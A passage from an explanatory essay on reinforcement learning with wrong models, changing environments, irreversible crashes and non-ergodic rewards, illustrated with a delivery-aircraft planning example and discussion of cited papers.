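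If the planner can't observe the added variable, the problem becomes a POMDP, and crashes and safe arrivals are poor evidence about the wind. Suppose the air stays in one regime for a long time, and a flight over the ridge has the same crash risk as before, 0.01 in wind and 0.001 in calm air. A safe flight is almost as likely in wind as in calm air, so it takes about 77 safe flights in a row to halve the odds that the regime is windy. If it is windy, the aircraft has a 54% chance of crashing during those 77 flights. Real aircraft have accelerometers and airspeed sensors that can reveal turbulence much sooner, but the planner still needs a model that connects their readings to the risk.

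The number of states is another limit. Suppose an operator records ten levels of wind speed, eight wind directions, ten temperatures, three degrees of icing, ten levels of battery health, five payload weights and ten levels of traffic. That makes 1.2 million combinations. At a crash risk of 0.001, seeing ten crashes in each would take 12 billion flights on average. The designer can reduce the number of flights needed by letting similar states share data, for instance by assuming that risk rises smoothly with wind speed. But if the assumption is wrong, more data may never correct the resulting error.

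Adding time to the state is the extreme case. Chen and Allen describe work by other researchers that improved the performance of existing learning algorithms by replacing the state s with the pair (t, s) in tasks of fixed length. Those algorithms could repeat the task, but in an operation that happens only once, each aircraft gets a single sample of one action at step 4,000. The enlarged model is stationary by construction, but the planner can't estimate its probabilities without assuming that they are similar at neighbouring time steps.

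### How a small error grows

When a planner's model is slightly wrong, it matters how far a policy's value in that model, V̂, can be from its true value, V. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward for any state and action. Let ε_P be the largest error in the transition probabilities, measured by summing the absolute differences over all possible next states. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max.

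From the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, the difference in any state is

V(s) − V̂(s) = (R − R̂) + γ Σ (P − P̂) V̂(s′) + γ Σ P (V(s′) − V̂(s′))

The first term is at most ε_R. In the second, the wrong model moves at most ε_P/2 of the probability from some next states to others. No two states can differ in value by more than R_max/(1−γ), so this term is at most γε_P R_max/(2(1−γ)). The last term is an average of the same kind of difference one step later. If D is the largest difference in any state, this term is at most γD. Adding the three limits gives

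D ≤ ε_R + γ ε_P R_max / (2(1−γ)) + γD

and solving for D gives

D ≤ ε_R / (1−γ) + γ ε_P R_max / (2(1−γ)²)

This is the simulation lemma, which *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states in an equivalent form. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, here 100 trips. A reward error is multiplied by the horizon once, because the planner repeats it on every trip. A transition error is multiplied by the horizon twice, because it also recurs on every trip and each time can affect all the trips that follow. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) accordingly treats reward errors as less severe than transition errors.

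The derivation also works for an environment that keeps changing, as long as the errors stay within ε_R and ε_P on every future date. It compares V̂ with a separate true value for each date.

When the risk on the ridge rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the expected reward is wrong by 0.09 and ε_P is 0.018. The bound is then 9 + 891 = 900, and almost all of it comes from the transition error. The actual error is about 412 (909 − 497).

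Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why the standard bound is so loose. It charges for a new error at every step, as if none of the probability had been misplaced before, and over a long horizon it can count more than the whole. In the delivery problem, an aircraft that has already crashed can't crash again. Lobel and Parr track how much of the two models' probability still overlaps after each step. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they obtain

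D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R) / (1−γ(1−ε_P/2))

For the delivery problem, this gives about 476 after scaling back. They also prove that no smaller bound can hold for all MDPs with the same γ and errors. Their worst case is a rewarding state that lasts forever in one model but, in the other, has a small chance at each step of leading to a permanent zero-reward state. The delivery problem has this form if the risk on the ridge rises from 0 to 0.009. So an unforeseen chance of a permanent crash is the most damaging transition error of its size.

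The difference between the bounds grows with the horizon. At γ = 0.999 the standard bound is about 90,000, although no policy can be worth more than 10,000. Lobel and Parr's bound is about 9,008, which is at least below that maximum.

The standard bound can still be useful for small errors. In the planner's model the ridge beats the valley by 109, and the valley's value doesn't depend on the risk over the ridge, so the ridge remains the better choice if the error in its value is below 109. The bound guarantees this for true risks up to about 0.0021, which covers most of the range, since the ridge is better up to 0.0025. Estimating a risk of 0.001 to within 0.0011, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 3,300 flights over the ridge. If the wind changes before then, the operator can't get such an estimate from crash records alone.

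The loss from planning in the wrong model can be smaller than the model's errors in value. Lobel and Parr show that the loss is at most the value error of the best policy plus that of the chosen one. In the outdated model of the delivery problem, the valley's value is correct and the ridge's is 412 too high, so the loss is at most 412. The ridge's value is 109 higher than the valley's in that model, so the planner chooses the ridge and loses 412 − 109 = 303. To guard against model errors, a planner can choose the policy whose lowest value across a set of plausible models is highest.

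### Learners that can't consider the truth

A learner that keeps updating its model still can't correct these mistakes if none of the models it considers is right, as with the planner that allows only one crash risk for all weather.

In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, Esponda and Pouzo (2016) study how such a learner behaves in the long run. Their decision-maker starts with a prior over a family of transition models P_θ, updates it by Bayes' rule after every step and maximises expected discounted reward. The decision-maker is misspecified if the family leaves out the true transition probabilities P.

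Write m(s, a) for the long-run share of time that the decision-maker spends in state s taking action a. The mismatch between a model and the truth is then

K(m, θ) = Σ m(s, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) ln [ P(s′ | s, a) / P_θ(s′ | s, a) ]

This is a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution fits another. States and actions that the decision-maker never visits have a weight of 0, so a model can be completely wrong about them without increasing the divergence.

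Esponda and Pouzo prove that if these shares settle down, the learner's beliefs concentrate on the models with the smallest mismatch. For a planner that assumes a single crash risk for all flights, the best-fitting risk is the average over the flights it makes. With one windy trip in ten, that average is 0.0019. If a cautious dispatcher cancels half of the windy flights, it falls to about 0.0015, although the weather and the aircraft have not changed. The best-fitting model therefore depends on the policy, which is itself chosen using the model.

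In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the policy is optimal given the beliefs, the beliefs give positive probability only to best-fitting models, and the weights m are a stationary distribution under that policy. Esponda and Pouzo prove that such an equilibrium exists when states and actions are finite, the models vary continuously with θ over a closed and bounded set, and every model in the family has models arbitrarily close to it that allow for every possible outcome.

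One of their examples shows how a worker's policy can make her beliefs less accurate. She doesn't realise that she is more likely to lose her job when new offers are scarce. When she turns down an offer, she sees an unbiased sample of the job market, but when she is fired, she sees an unusually bad one. She becomes too pessimistic and accepts wages that are too low. Since she now turns down fewer offers, she does more of her searching after being fired, which biases her sample further.

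Esponda and Pouzo show that steady behaviour corresponds to a Berk–Nash equilibrium if the decision-maker is sufficiently impatient. This may not hold for a patient one, so for that case they also require that the decision-maker no longer expects any observation to change its beliefs. In their example, an agent can pay for the chance of a risky investment next period. The investment is profitable under only one of two hypotheses, but its appearance proves the other. An agent with fixed beliefs of one half on each would value the chance highly, while an agent that updates its beliefs knows that it will never want the investment. The theorem doesn't guarantee that behaviour settles down.

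In the delivery problem, an operator can settle into an equilibrium in which it holds a false belief. Suppose a windy season convinces the operator that the risk on the ridge is 0.01, so it moves all its flights to the valley. If the wind then drops permanently, the operator gives up 109 in value and never finds out, because it no longer flies over the ridge and so gets no evidence against its belief. This can happen even if the operator's family of models includes the true one. Esponda and Pouzo rule out such cases by requiring the equilibrium to survive small amounts of experimentation with every action. Their proof that an equilibrium meeting this requirement exists assumes that the MDP is communicating, which is false if a crash is permanent.

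A crash also makes the basic definition uninformative. An aircraft that always takes the ridge eventually crashes and stays crashed. Every model predicts that a crashed aircraft stays crashed, so all models fit the long-run data perfectly, whatever risk they assign to the ridge. Zhu and Han avoid the problem by assuming that every stationary policy produces an ergodic chain, which excludes the delivery problem. With infinitely many states, an equilibrium may not exist. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives an example in which the process has no stationary distribution, so there are no long-run weights for fitting the beliefs.

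All of these results assume that the true probabilities are fixed. They cover wind that switches between regimes by a constant rule, provided the true state includes the regime and the learner's models leave it out. They don't describe a learner in an environment whose rules keep changing in new ways.

### Is a changing environment only a fixed one with missing state?

One objection is that an environment seems non-stationary only because the description of its state is incomplete. The risk on the ridge changes because the wind changes, which in turn depends on pressure and temperature elsewhere. A state that included all of these variables would change according to fixed laws. If some change still had no known cause, the planner could add the date to the state.

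The objection is mathematically correct, and research on changing environments often relies on it. Keplinger and colleagues use a model in which the environment's parameters follow their own random process. If that process has fixed rules, adding the parameters and the time since their last change to the state gives a stationary MDP, or a POMDP if the planner can't observe them. The advice is also practical when the missing variable can be measured and keeps returning to the same values. In the example with one windy trip in ten, it was worth 59.

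Adding variables to the state helps much less with a change that happens once. If someone builds a wind farm at the end of the ridge, the state can include "wind farm present", but the operator has no recorded flights with that value. A Bayesian planner whose prior rules out the wind farm's effects can't learn them from any amount of data. For adaptive rivals, a complete state would have to describe the internal workings of their planning software, including what it has inferred about the operator's policy.

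Run and Ding accept that the POMDP view justifies treating the current regime as a hidden variable, but argue that it doesn't determine which old records a system with limited memory should keep. Records from last winter may mislead a planner in July and become useful again in December, while those from before a permanent fault may never be useful again. An exact belief would account for both cases, but calculating it requires a correct model of how regimes begin, end and return.

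Adding the date to the state makes the MDP stationary, but it also makes it non-ergodic, because the aircraft can never return to an earlier date. The MDP isn't communicating and its diameter is infinite, even if the aircraft can recover from every crash. Several of the learning guarantees therefore don't apply, because they need states that the aircraft can revisit.

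## What goes wrong when a mistake cannot be undone?

A learner without a model, like Q-learning on the ridge, discovers a trap only by falling into it, when it is too late to use the knowledge. Choosing trials more cleverly doesn't solve this unless the learner has another source of information about the danger.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to two untried actions. One leads to a state called Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where reward is low forever. The learner has no information about which is which.

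Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and the learner picks the left-hand action with probability q. The expected loss over T steps is q(T−1) if the left-hand action leads to Hell, and (1−q)(T−1) if the right-hand action does. At least one of these is (T−1)/2 or more, so no rule can guarantee an expected loss that grows more slowly than T. Tossing a coin gives the best guarantee, an expected loss of (T−1)/2, which is half the available reward.

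An operator often has a safe option, but this doesn't restore the guarantee. Suppose the delivery operator knows that the valley earns 8 per trip and has never tried the ridge. The ridge might be harmless and earn 10, or it might destroy the first aircraft sent over it. If the ridge is harmless, the operator loses 2 on every trip until it tries the ridge, so it has to try early to limit that loss. But its records are the same in both cases until the first ridge flight, so it would try a deadly ridge just as early and then lose the valley's 8 on every later trip.

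Plaut and colleagues conclude that any useful guarantee must also assume that the learner can recover from every error, knows something about the danger in advance, or can get help from outside. Their own algorithm asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Aircraft designers know a great deal in advance, such as where the ground is and how slowly a wing can fly before it stalls. The argument therefore applies to what they don't know, such as how much risk the wind adds over a particular ridge.

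In the online discussion *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, one participant dismisses regret bounds for advanced AI altogether on the grounds that no real action is fully recoverable. Another replies that a bound relative to the learner's own prior beliefs needs only some actions to be approximately recoverable. The reply seems right for aircraft, because the battery wear from each flight reduces the value of later trips only slightly, whereas a crash prevents them all.

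### Regret measured after the crash

Many papers on discounted learning avoid the problem by using the kind of regret that Jaksch and colleagues attribute to Strehl and Littman, which ignores what an earlier crash has cost. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) uses

Regret(T) = Σ over t of [ V*(sₜ) − Vₜ(sₜ) ]

where V* is the best achievable value, Vₜ is the value of what the learner does from time t on, and sₜ is the learner's own state at that time. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) calls this definition standard and multiplies it by 1−γ, to put it on the scale of a single reward.

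An aircraft that always takes the ridge when the crash risk is 0.01, and never learns anything, still counts as having learned successfully if the measure is whether average regret per trip tends to zero. The best achievable value is 800, from the valley, and the ridge is worth 497, so each trip in service adds 303 to the regret, or about 3 after scaling. The aircraft makes 100 trips on average, counting the one on which it crashes, and adds no regret after it crashes. The expected total therefore levels off at about 303, and the average per trip tends to zero. If the ridge were certain to destroy the aircraft on the first trip, the total would be only 8.

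Plaut and colleagues instead run the learner and the reference policy separately from the same start. Over 10,000 trips, the aircraft in the valley collects a total reward of 80,000, while the one on the ridge collects about 990 before it crashes. The regret is the difference, about 79,000.

The own-state definition tests whether a learner does well from wherever it is, which is sensible when every state is recoverable. It also permits guarantees where the stricter definition allows none. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) notes that traps make worst-case regret grow in proportion to time in general environments. The paper restores a useful bound by assuming recoverability, meaning that a learner that has followed the worst policy until now can still obtain most of the value by switching to the best one. The delivery problem violates this assumption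 at the first crash. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning* also notes that a learner may get stuck in bad states within its first few steps, and describes this as a fundamental limitation of the discounted setting.

Asymptotic optimality, a goal for learners in very general environments, has the same weakness. It requires the learner's value to approach the best value achievable from its present position. *AIXIjs* (2017) points out that once the learner falls into a trap, every policy meets this requirement, because all policies do equally well there.

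### How much exploration can an aircraft survive?

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study a learner that is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. They assume that no course of action in the true environment has close to the maximum possible value. The learner can therefore never rule out that an untested action leads to something better, so it has to keep testing. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the learner's destruction, the learner is eventually either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer gets recognisable opportunities to destroy itself, as a permanently grounded aircraft would not.

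The theorem matters less for a real aircraft than its title suggests. A designer can rule out most computable environments, and "eventually" may mean after any aircraft's service life has ended. Suppose a learner normally takes the valley but tries the ridge with probability 1/t on trip t, and each ridge flight has a 0.001 risk of a crash. Over unlimited trips it is certain to crash, because it would otherwise fly the ridge infinitely many times, but it has about a 98.6% chance of surviving the first million trips.

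Survival depends on how quickly the risk falls. If εₜ is the chance of entering a trap on trip t, given survival until then, the chance of surviving T trips is

(1−ε₁) × (1−ε₂) × … × (1−ε_T)

Any constant risk above zero drives this product to zero, and a falling risk can too. If εₜ = 1/(t+1), the average risk per trip tends to zero, but the product is 1/(T+1), or about 0.001 after 1,000 trips. If εₜ = 1/(t+1)², half of all aircraft survive forever. For the product to stay above zero, the sum of the risks must be finite, which is stricter than the usual requirement that average losses vanish. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore requires the total chance of catastrophe, not just the average per step, to approach zero.

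In simulations, ordinary learning algorithms can do badly without resets. One task in *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) is to steer a robot past a sink that pulls harder than the robot can push. A standard learning algorithm ended up trapped in none of its test runs with the sink at its smallest setting, in 63% at a quarter of the range, and in 93% at the full setting. In a second task, a robot arm learned to push objects close to a table's edge. The share of runs in which an object ended up out of reach rose from 10% to 95% as the margin shrank. Algorithms designed for learning without resets also fell into the sink, as did others designed for safety.

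A larger hazard might simply make a task harder, so the experimenters built a second version of each task with the same layout but a reversible failure. In one, the sink pulls with only 80% of the robot's maximum force. In the other, a shelf within the arm's reach catches falling objects. No learner ended up trapped in either version, which is good evidence that irreversibility caused the failures, at least in simulation. It is less certain which states are irreversible, because the simulator labels a state irreversible when its search finds no way back, and the search can miss one. Learners with resets also avoided the traps, but an aircraft can't be reset in flight.

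### What a hundred safe flights prove

An operator might hope to measure the risk on the ridge before relying on it. Suppose the risk is either 0.001 or 0.01, as in the earlier example of hidden wind. A run of 100 ridge flights without a crash has a probability of

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90 if p = 0.001, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 if p = 0.01.

The whole run therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of only 2.5. A single crash favours the higher risk by a factor of 10, which cancels the evidence from about 254 safe flights. The operator needs about 331 safe flights to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower risk from safe flights alone. If the true risk is 0.01, the aircraft has a 96% chance of crashing before it completes them.

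Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that a learner observes whether a catastrophe occurred but not how probable it was. They acknowledge that a learner can sometimes detect close calls. An operator would learn more from a recorded near miss with terrain than from another uneventful arrival.

If arrivals and crashes are the only evidence, a single aircraft gains nothing from experimenting. Each safe flight makes the ridge look safer, and a crash ends all further choices, so the aircraft never gets evidence that would make it switch from the ridge to the valley. Its real options are therefore to take the ridge until it crashes or to take the valley forever. If q is its initial probability that the ridge's risk is 0.001, the ridge is worth 909q + 497(1−q), which exceeds 800 only when q is above about 0.74. An operator that starts at 0.5 chooses the valley and never learns the ridge's true risk,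 while one that starts at 0.8 keeps choosing the ridge even if the true risk is 0.01.

A fleet can do better, because the surviving aircraft can change route after one crashes, but the operator loses an aircraft to learn that the route is dangerous.

### Would a large crash penalty be enough?

A natural reply is to subtract a large penalty for every crash. If the penalty is C, the ridge and the valley are equally good when

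2 = p(802 + C)

At p = 0.001, any penalty above 1,198 makes the valley a better choice than the ridge. With such a penalty, a planner given the correct p will avoid the ridge, as the designer intended.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for systems without randomness. If there is a limit on how long a system can take to fail once failure is unavoidable, then some finite penalty, or any larger one, makes every optimal controller avoid failure wherever it can. The penalty has to allow for the delay between the fatal decision and the failure. For example, an aircraft may be too low to clear a ridge long before it crashes. If the crash comes 50 steps later, discounting shrinks the penalty, so the designer must multiply it by about 1.7 for a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and by 194 for γ = 0.9.

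The result is weaker when outcomes depend on chance. In the delivery problem, the penalty needed to keep the aircraft off the ridge is 2/p − 802, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. No single penalty is large enough for every positive risk, so choosing a penalty means choosing an acceptable risk. Penalties also work poorly when the designer wants to permit limited risk. If the operator allows the ridge on half of all trips at p = 0.001, only a penalty of exactly 1,198 makes that mixture optimal, and always taking the ridge is then optimal too. Massiani and colleagues construct a similar example, in which one optimal policy of the penalised problem always fails.

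The larger difficulty is that a penalty contains no information about p. For a planner that weighs its beliefs, a penalty of 500 raises the confidence needed to use the ridge from about 0.74 to 0.90, but provides no evidence to justify the extra confidence. A Q-learner that starts without prior knowledge is worse off, because after 100 safe ridge flights it has never incurred the penalty, and its table is the same whether the penalty is a thousand or a million.

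In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested penalties on Atari games. In Pong, they defined a catastrophe as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen. A human first blocked every such move. The experimenters then removed the block and left only a penalty, which was larger than anything the learner could earn in an episode. The rate of catastrophes fell but never seemed to reach zero, because the learner's neural network gradually forgot how bad they were and the learner had to cause more of them to relearn it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) reports the same cycle of forgetting and relearning in deep Q-networks, which store Q-values in a neural network.

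Forgetting is a defect of particular training methods, and better methods might fix it. But they wouldn't help a single aircraft that has to crash once before the penalty has any effect.

### How discounting can hide a trap

A planner with perfect knowledge of the risk can still fly into a trap if its discount factor is too low. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.01, always taking the ridge is worth

V = 10 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 91,

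and the valley is worth 8/(1−0.9) = 80. The planner correctly chooses the ridge by its own criterion. Yet the chance of surviving 1,000 trips is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. At this discount factor the ridge remains the better route up to a risk of about 0.024, roughly ten times the limit at γ = 0.99.

Discounting can make a delayed crash count for almost nothing. Suppose the operator can skip an inspection, which saves 2 once but makes a crash certain after 40 more valley trips. At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the reward lost after the crash is worth only 0.9⁴⁰ × 80 ≈ 1.2 today, so skipping the inspection is optimal. At γ = 0.99, the same loss is worth about 535, so skipping is no longer optimal.

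Whether this is a mistake depends on what γ stands for. If the operation really has a 10% chance of closing after each trip, it will last ten trips on average, and its chance of surviving 1,000 hardly matters. But designers also have a computational reason to prefer a low γ. By the contraction bound, value iteration needs 66 rounds to shrink an error a thousandfold at γ = 0.9 and 688 rounds at γ = 0.99. A designer who lowers γ to save computing time also raises the crash risk that the planner will accept. (Whether any expected sum is the right objective for a single aircraft is a further question, which concerns averages over time.)

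### When the wind removes the way home

Traps become more dangerous when the environment also changes. In a fixed environment, the operator can stop testing the ridge once it has enough records. After 100 test flights at p = 0.001, the aircraft has a 90% chance of having survived. In a changing environment, the records go out of date, so the operator has to keep testing. With one test in every 50 trips, the chance of survival falls to 82% after 10,000 trips and 14% after 100,000, even if the risk never rises.

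A change in the environment can also create a trap. Suppose a drone is 10 km from its base, has an airspeed of 15 m/s and has enough battery for 1,500 seconds of flight. Against a headwind of 5 m/s, its ground speed is 10 m/s and it gets home in 1,000 seconds. If the headwind rises to 10 m/s, its ground speed drops to 5 m/s and the journey takes 2,000 seconds. That is longer than the battery lasts, so the drone can no longer get home, even though it has not moved or made a decision.

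The drone can return from at most 1,500 × (15 − w) metres away, where w is the headwind in metres per second. That is 15 km at 5 m/s and 7.5 km at 10 m/s. Massiani and colleagues call the set of states from which a system can avoid failure forever the viability kernel, and they derive it from fixed dynamics. For the drone, the corresponding set shrinks as the headwind strengthens. A planner that calculated the set before take-off in a 5 m/s headwind would still treat a position 10 km out as safe after the headwind rose to 10 m/s.

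Even if the drone detects the change immediately, it still can't reach the base. In Shaik and Venkataraman's table-top task, when the object started close to the edge, a safety system given the simulator's own labels of irreversible states did no better than no safety system, because the object was already sliding outwards and the arm couldn't reach around to stop it. Turning for home earlier can help the drone. If it has already been flying home for 500 seconds when the wind rises, it is 5 km out with 1,000 seconds of battery left, which is exactly enough to reach the base.

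Other landing sites can also help. In a 10 m/s wind, the drone can fly crosswind at a ground speed of about 11 m/s and reach a field 10 km to the side in about 900 seconds. Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on where the drone may land as well as on the wind and the battery.

The drone must also know which site is usable. Suppose it can reach either of two fields but not both, and one of them is closed, with equal probability for each. Landing at the open field would be safe, but the drone doesn't know which one is open, so any plan it chooses has a 50% chance of failing. Moldovan and Abbeel's safety criterion limits exploration to policies that keep the probability of return sufficiently high. They use an abstract version of this example to explain why the criterion requires a single return policy that works across the models the learner considers possible.

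## Is expected reward the wrong goal for a single aircraft?

Every value calculated so far for the delivery problem is an expectation, an average over all possible futures, but a single aircraft will have only one of them. The physicist Ole Peters argues that such an average can mislead anyone who has only one run. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) calls it "a pernicious error" to assume that a quantity's average over time always equals its expected value. His alternative, ergodicity economics, maximises the rate at which wealth grows over a single long run.

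*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) applies the argument to machines. Its example is a hypothetical self-driving car that reaches its destination very fast on half of its journeys and crashes on the other half. The car's average return could be high, but a passenger in a crash does not benefit from that average.

### A bet that is good on average

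The standard illustration is a repeated coin toss. A player starts with 100 and stakes everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%, so the player's expected money grows by 5% a round. But a typical long run has about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The player therefore typically loses about 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

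The mean grows because of a shrinking minority of very lucky players. After 1,000 rounds, only about one player in 7,000 has more than 100, yet the mean is about 1.5 × 10²³.

If the player stakes only a fraction F each time, the mean grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F a round, which is largest when F is 1. A typical run grows by a factor of

√[ (1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) ] = √(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²)

which is largest at F = 0.25. Staking a quarter makes a typical run grow by about 0.6% a round, staking half leaves it where it began, and staking more than half makes it shrink. Gamblers know this rule as the Kelly criterion. It doesn't remove the risk. After 1,000 rounds at a quarter, the median player has about 50,000, but 4% of players have less than they started with.

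Baumann and colleagues tested whether a learning algorithm would choose risky stakes in the bet. They had proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm, choose F in each round. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds. The median player finished with 0.00025, and the mean was 115. In a million further runs, the mean was about 48,000 because the larger sample included more of the rare winners. According to Baumann and colleagues, PPO assigned a high value to risky stakes because its training had included a few such winners.

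They then rewarded PPO with the change in the logarithm of the player's money instead of the change in the money itself. The median rose to 5,645 and the mean over 100 runs to 15,883. A constant stake of about a tenth of the player's money would produce roughly these figures, so PPO had learned to stake less than the amount given by the Kelly criterion.

### Three ways to change what the learner maximises

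The logarithm suits the coin toss because every round multiplies the player's money, and a designer who knows the rules can work this out in advance. The 2026 review by Baumann and colleagues describes three methods for learners that don't know the rules.

One is to learn the transformation from data. The aim is a function h of the accumulated return R whose changes have the same average and spread at every level of R. If v(u) is the variance of the next change when the return is u, a suitable function is

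h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u)

When the player stakes everything, the next change is +0.5u or −0.4u, so its standard deviation is 0.45u. The integrand is then proportional to 1/u, and its integral gives the logarithm. If the rules are unknown, the program records a run, plots the logarithm of each squared change against the return at that point, and fits a smooth curve to estimate v. PPO trained on the resulting function reached a median of about 17,500 in the coin toss.

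Baumann and colleagues also tested the method on two standard control tasks, changing the machine between training and testing. When the pole on a cart was twice as long as in training, the method did slightly better than the ordinary algorithm. When a two-part robot arm had a longer link, only the method still reached the target. Each result is an average of five runs, and the tests measure robustness to a changed machine more directly than long-run growth. The method also needs a complete record of returns before it can update, and its transformation ignores the state, so it would treat an aircraft in calm air and one in a storm the same way if their accumulated returns were equal.

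Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, instead add a growth term to the usual objective:

(1 − λ) × expected discounted reward + λ × long-run growth rate

The designer sets λ between 0 and 1. The program estimates the growth rate with a modified geometric mean. It adds up the rewards over N steps, takes the Nth root of the total's absolute value and restores the sign. The method beat ordinary multi-step Q-learning for every non-zero λ tested in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and for most in a pole-balancing task.

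Growth probably does not explain these results. The window in Lunar Lander was only two steps long, so the extra term was little more than a square root of recent reward. A square root also shrinks large losses, turning a crash penalty of −900 into −30. The theory assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out a permanent crash.

The remaining method leaves the rewards unchanged and makes the learner face the same choice many times within one training episode. Suppose the learner can either keep its money or stake all of it on the coin toss, and the coin is biased. Taking the toss gives a higher expected value until the chance of tails reaches 0.56, but it gives higher long-run growth only until that chance reaches 0.44. Learners trained on single rounds stop taking the toss near 0.56, while those trained on long sequences stop near 0.44. *Model-Agnostic Solutions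 for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts* (2026) extends the method from tables of values to neural networks, which can handle continuous choices such as the size of a stake.

According to the review, the shift occurs because extreme gains are so rare in long sequences that the average a learner sees resembles a typical run. But the true expected value still favours the toss up to 0.56, however long the sequence. So the method seems to work because the learner rarely encounters the lucky runs, and PPO's failure shows what can happen when it does. The review notes that all three methods have so far solved only fairly simple problems.

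### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that is much closer to an aircraft. It earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and carries a 1% risk of destruction on each trip, while the safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route therefore earns an average of 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points a trip, and the safe route earns 80. Baumann and colleagues conclude that the direct route looks better on average, but the safe route is better in the long run because a robot that keeps taking the direct route will almost surely be destroyed.

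That comparison gives the direct route credit for the present trip and charges nothing for the deliveries that a destroyed robot will never make. The expected total over n trips does include them. It is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

for the direct route and 80n for the safe one. Over 22 trips the direct route is ahead, 1,768 to 1,760. Over 23 it is behind, 1,839 to 1,840, and the gap widens from there. A planner that maximises the expected total and may switch between routes does better still, by taking the safe route until the last 11 trips, when little future is left to lose. With endless trips and discounting, the safe route wins at any discount factor above about 0.92. So the fault in this example lies in scoring single trips, and an ordinary expected sum corrects it.

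The result depends on what the robot does with the time it saves on the direct route. If it can start a new delivery as soon as it finishes the last, it makes two direct trips in the time of one safe trip, and the safe route has the higher expected total only after 1,900 time steps.

The coin toss is different because its gains have no upper limit, so a few players can become rich enough to determine the mean. A few lucky robots can't, because no robot can earn more than 90 points on any trip. When rewards per step are bounded, the expected long-run average is the mean of the long-run averages of the individual runs. For the robot it is 0 on the direct route and 80 on the safe one, the same figures that a single endless run would give. Average-reward learning, which the review rejects because it would stake everything on the coin toss, therefore picks the right route for the robot.

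When crashes are possible, the typical run can be a worse guide than the mean. Early losses lower the robot's mean, whereas rare winners raise the mean of the coin toss. The median robot on the direct route completes 68 deliveries and earns 6,120 points, so a planner that compared medians would prefer that route for any operation of up to 76 trips, while one that compared expected totals would stop preferring it at 23.

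A planner could instead maximize average reward over an endless run, but then any risk of a permanent crash is unacceptable. In the delivery problem, the planner would choose the valley even if the ridge's crash risk were only one in a billion per trip. If the valley carried a risk of one in a trillion, both routes would have an average of 0, and the criterion could not rank them. Real aircraft always carry some risk, so their planners need a finite horizon or a discount factor, though heavy discounting can hide a distant trap.

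Multiplicative growth can still matter to the business that owns the aircraft. If an operator spends its profits on more aircraft, its fleet grows or shrinks by a percentage each year, and risking the whole fleet in one season resembles staking everything on the coin.

### The defence of expected utility

Economists have an older answer to the coin toss, expected-utility theory. It assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good that outcome is to the person choosing, and maximises expected utility instead of expected money. Collins calculates in *Ergodicity economics* that, with the logarithm as the utility function, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × ln 150 + 0.5 × ln 60 = 4.55, less than the 4.61 of keeping 100. Farmer likewise notes in *The Peters Paradox* that a person with logarithmic utility would turn down Peters's bets.

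Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) argue in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. In their view, expected utility ranks uncertain prospects and applies to one person making one decision. Nobody has to receive the average, so it has meaning without parallel worlds or endless repetition. The classic justifications, by Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage, derive expected utility maximization from requirements on consistent choice.

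This answers the objection that an expectation is meaningless for a single aircraft, but it doesn't settle which utility function the aircraft should have. Growth maximisation gives a definite answer. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares growth maximisation with expected utility on a standard problem, dividing money between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with average return μ and volatility σ. Growth maximisation puts a fraction (μ − r)/σ² into the risky asset. Expected utility, with a common family of utility functions, puts in (μ − r)/(aσ²), where a is the investor's risk aversion. The two agree when a = 1, which is logarithmic utility. In the coin toss, an investor with a = 2 would stake about an eighth of their wealth, instead of the quarter that maximises growth.

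Toda concludes that growth maximisation adds little to ideas from the 1950s, and complains that it does not address ordinary problems such as how much to spend and save over a lifetime. His title overstates his argument, since he accepts that the investment rule is testable.

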